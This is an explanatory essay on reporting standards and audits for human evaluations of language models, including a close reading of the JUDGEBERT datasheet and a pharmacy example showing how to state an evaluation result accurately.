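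A completed checklist doesn't make a study good. For example, an author who writes "the evaluators were not blinded" has satisfied CHART's point on blinding. Both medical groups state that their checklists are for reporting studies, not for appraising their quality.

QUEST, a 2024 framework for human evaluation of language models in health care, is mainly a guide to designing a study. The name stands for five groups of qualities that reviewers should consider: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style and persona, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. It could help the manager decide what to put on her form, but she would still need a reporting checklist.

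HEDS 3.0, CHART and TRIPOD-LLM were all published in 2025. CHART's developers planned to discuss new research every six months until 2026, but its entry in the EQUATOR Network's register of health research guidelines, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, lists only the 2025 versions. The TRIPOD-LLM panel planned to meet every three months. Gallifant and colleagues warn that the printed TRIPOD-LLM checklist will probably go out of date and direct authors to the project's website for the current one.

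*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (February 2026) is another medical checklist. It has 44 points and covers in more detail how much answers vary between runs and whether the test questions could have been in the model's training data. About two-thirds of the group that developed it specialise in AI for radiology, and the group didn't test the checklist with outside users before releasing it. They plan to revise it every two years.

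### What one completed datasheet reveals

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated metric that estimates whether a simplified insurance clause keeps its legal meaning. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym can change that meaning. In Quebec law, for example, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile". The researchers trained and tested the metric on scores from 1 to 10 that five law students gave to 297 French passages simplified by GPT-4. They attached a completed copy of an earlier version of the HEDS form to their paper.

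The form classes the five students as experts. They were in at least their second year of law school and had an interest in insurance law. The researchers recruited them through a university job advertisement, interviewed them, paid them, and didn't tell them which model had written the text. These details let a reader who thinks the task needs practising insurance lawyers give the scores less weight. The reader couldn't have known to do so if the paper had mentioned only "five legal experts".

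The form also gives a statistical power of 0.33 for a comparison between two automated metrics, a version of JUDGEBERT and BERTScore. At that power, the study would probably miss a difference of the size the researchers assumed. This weakens the paper's claim that JUDGEBERT matches human judgment better than existing metrics do, at least for its closest competitor. The figure doesn't show that five evaluators were too few, and it doesn't measure how reliable the students' scores were.

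For legal meaning, the five students' raw agreement was 26% and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10. Raw agreement is a harsh measure on a ten-point scale if an 8 and a 9 count as a disagreement. But two of the students were also stricter than the other three, and the researchers averaged all five scores. A metric trained on those averages is fitted to a compromise between two standards, which may not match the standard of any actual lawyer.

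Some of the answers on the form conflict with each other or with the results. Beauchemin and colleagues ticked "objective" for the type of judgment. The form defines an objective judgment as one that always gives the same score when repeated, which is hard to believe here given an alpha of 0.10. They entered "for preregistration" at the top but later answered that they hadn't preregistered the design. They also reported that they had no ethics approval and hadn't tested the findings on legal meaning for statistical significance.

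The researchers picked 312 passages by hand, then randomly set aside 15 for practice and used the other 297 in the study. This explains another apparent conflict, in which the form describes the selection of passages as manual and the paper describes it as random.

Beauchemin and colleagues disclosed enough for outsiders to find the problems in their study, which is unusual. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the study was worse than others.

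### What audits found

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long passages of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details about the evaluation and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. They expected most studies to need about 15 or 16 of these details, but the median paper reported seven.

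| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that the reviewers judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
| Instructions to reviewers | about 50% |
| Agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| Reviewers' pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

Among the papers that gave these numbers, the median study had three reviewers and 170 texts. The pharmacy's study was about this size. Without a power analysis, readers can't tell whether the researchers planned the sample size or were limited by funding.

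Mei and colleagues also wrote an example paragraph about their own study to show how briefly authors can report such details. It gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, while the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the paragraph gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 and the methods section 0.46 to 0.52. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but they are a good reason to copy figures directly from the analysis into the summary.

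Audits of medical studies have found similar gaps. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions, and most didn't give enough information to identify the model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most explained their background and aims well, but many left out details of the model and the prompts, and few shared their code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* also found reporting inadequate in radiology.

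Missing details also stop other researchers from repeating a study. The ReproHum project, which set out to repeat earlier human evaluations in language research, reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers it considered were suitable. The rest would have been too difficult to repeat, or were missing information that the project could not obtain. All but one of the experiments it then selected turned out to have flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating, so the project changed its plan and standardised the experiments before running them. Researchers in the project complete one form for the original study and another for the repetition, and Belz and Thomson developed the new HEDS questions mainly from this work.

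Researchers disagree about how much checklists help. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved after earlier medical guidelines appeared. Mei and colleagues are less hopeful because authors already complete checklists for language conferences without outside checks, and reviewers rarely audit the answers. These views are compatible, since a checklist can help careful authors notice missing details without making careless authors accurate.

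It helps if the answers are easy to check. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a TRIPOD-LLM checklist that matches each point to a section of the paper, so a referee can look up any claim quickly. The manager could also find missing details by giving her draft to a pharmacist elsewhere and asking what else he would need to know to repeat the study.

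### How long does a result stay current?

A company may replace a model before a study of it appears in print. Huo and colleagues searched for the 137 studies in October 2023 and published their full review in February 2025, when every model in those studies was more than a year old.

The assistant can also change during a study. Gallifant and colleagues want authors to state whether the model was frozen or could change while they collected their data. If the supplier had updated the pharmacy's assistant after the first 50 answers, the 78% would combine results from two different versions.

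The acceptance rate is the first result to go out of date. The manager can't assume that a new version will also reach 78%, because an update could improve most answers and make those about drug interactions worse. Claims that an assistant *can't* do something go out of date especially quickly and may be false by the next release. Rankings of assistants expire when any of the companies updates its product.

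Other parts of the study last longer. If the developer hasn't trained on the 100 queries, the manager can put them to the new version and use the same form. Any answers her pharmacists wrote remain a useful comparison until the medical guidelines change. The list of seven error types is still a useful starting point, but the kappa of 0.38 may not hold for new answers.

Findings about methods of judging can remain useful for years after the model is outdated. The pharmacotherapy study of ChatGPT 3.5 does not show what a current assistant would write, but it still shows that doctors can agree on which answer is better while disagreeing about which answers contain errors.

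The manager should name the tested version next to the main result, not only in an appendix. She should also state what would require a new test, such as a change to the model, the prompt or the search tools.

### Rewriting the headline

Suppose the pharmacy's press office announces, "AI answers patients' questions as safely as pharmacists." The study didn't include any answers by pharmacists, so it can't support the comparison. The reviewers rejected 22 of the 100 answers, two of them for a wrong dose. A sample of 100 answers is also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. The word "AI" also implies that the result applies to the whole technology, but the manager tested one version of one product on queries from one pharmacy.

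An accurate sentence is longer:

> In February, two pharmacists reviewed the replies that one version of an AI assistant had drafted to 100 queries chosen at random from their pharmacy's records. After discussion, they accepted 78 of the replies (95% confidence interval 69% to 85%). The study did not compare the assistant with pharmacists or show that its replies are safe to send unchecked.
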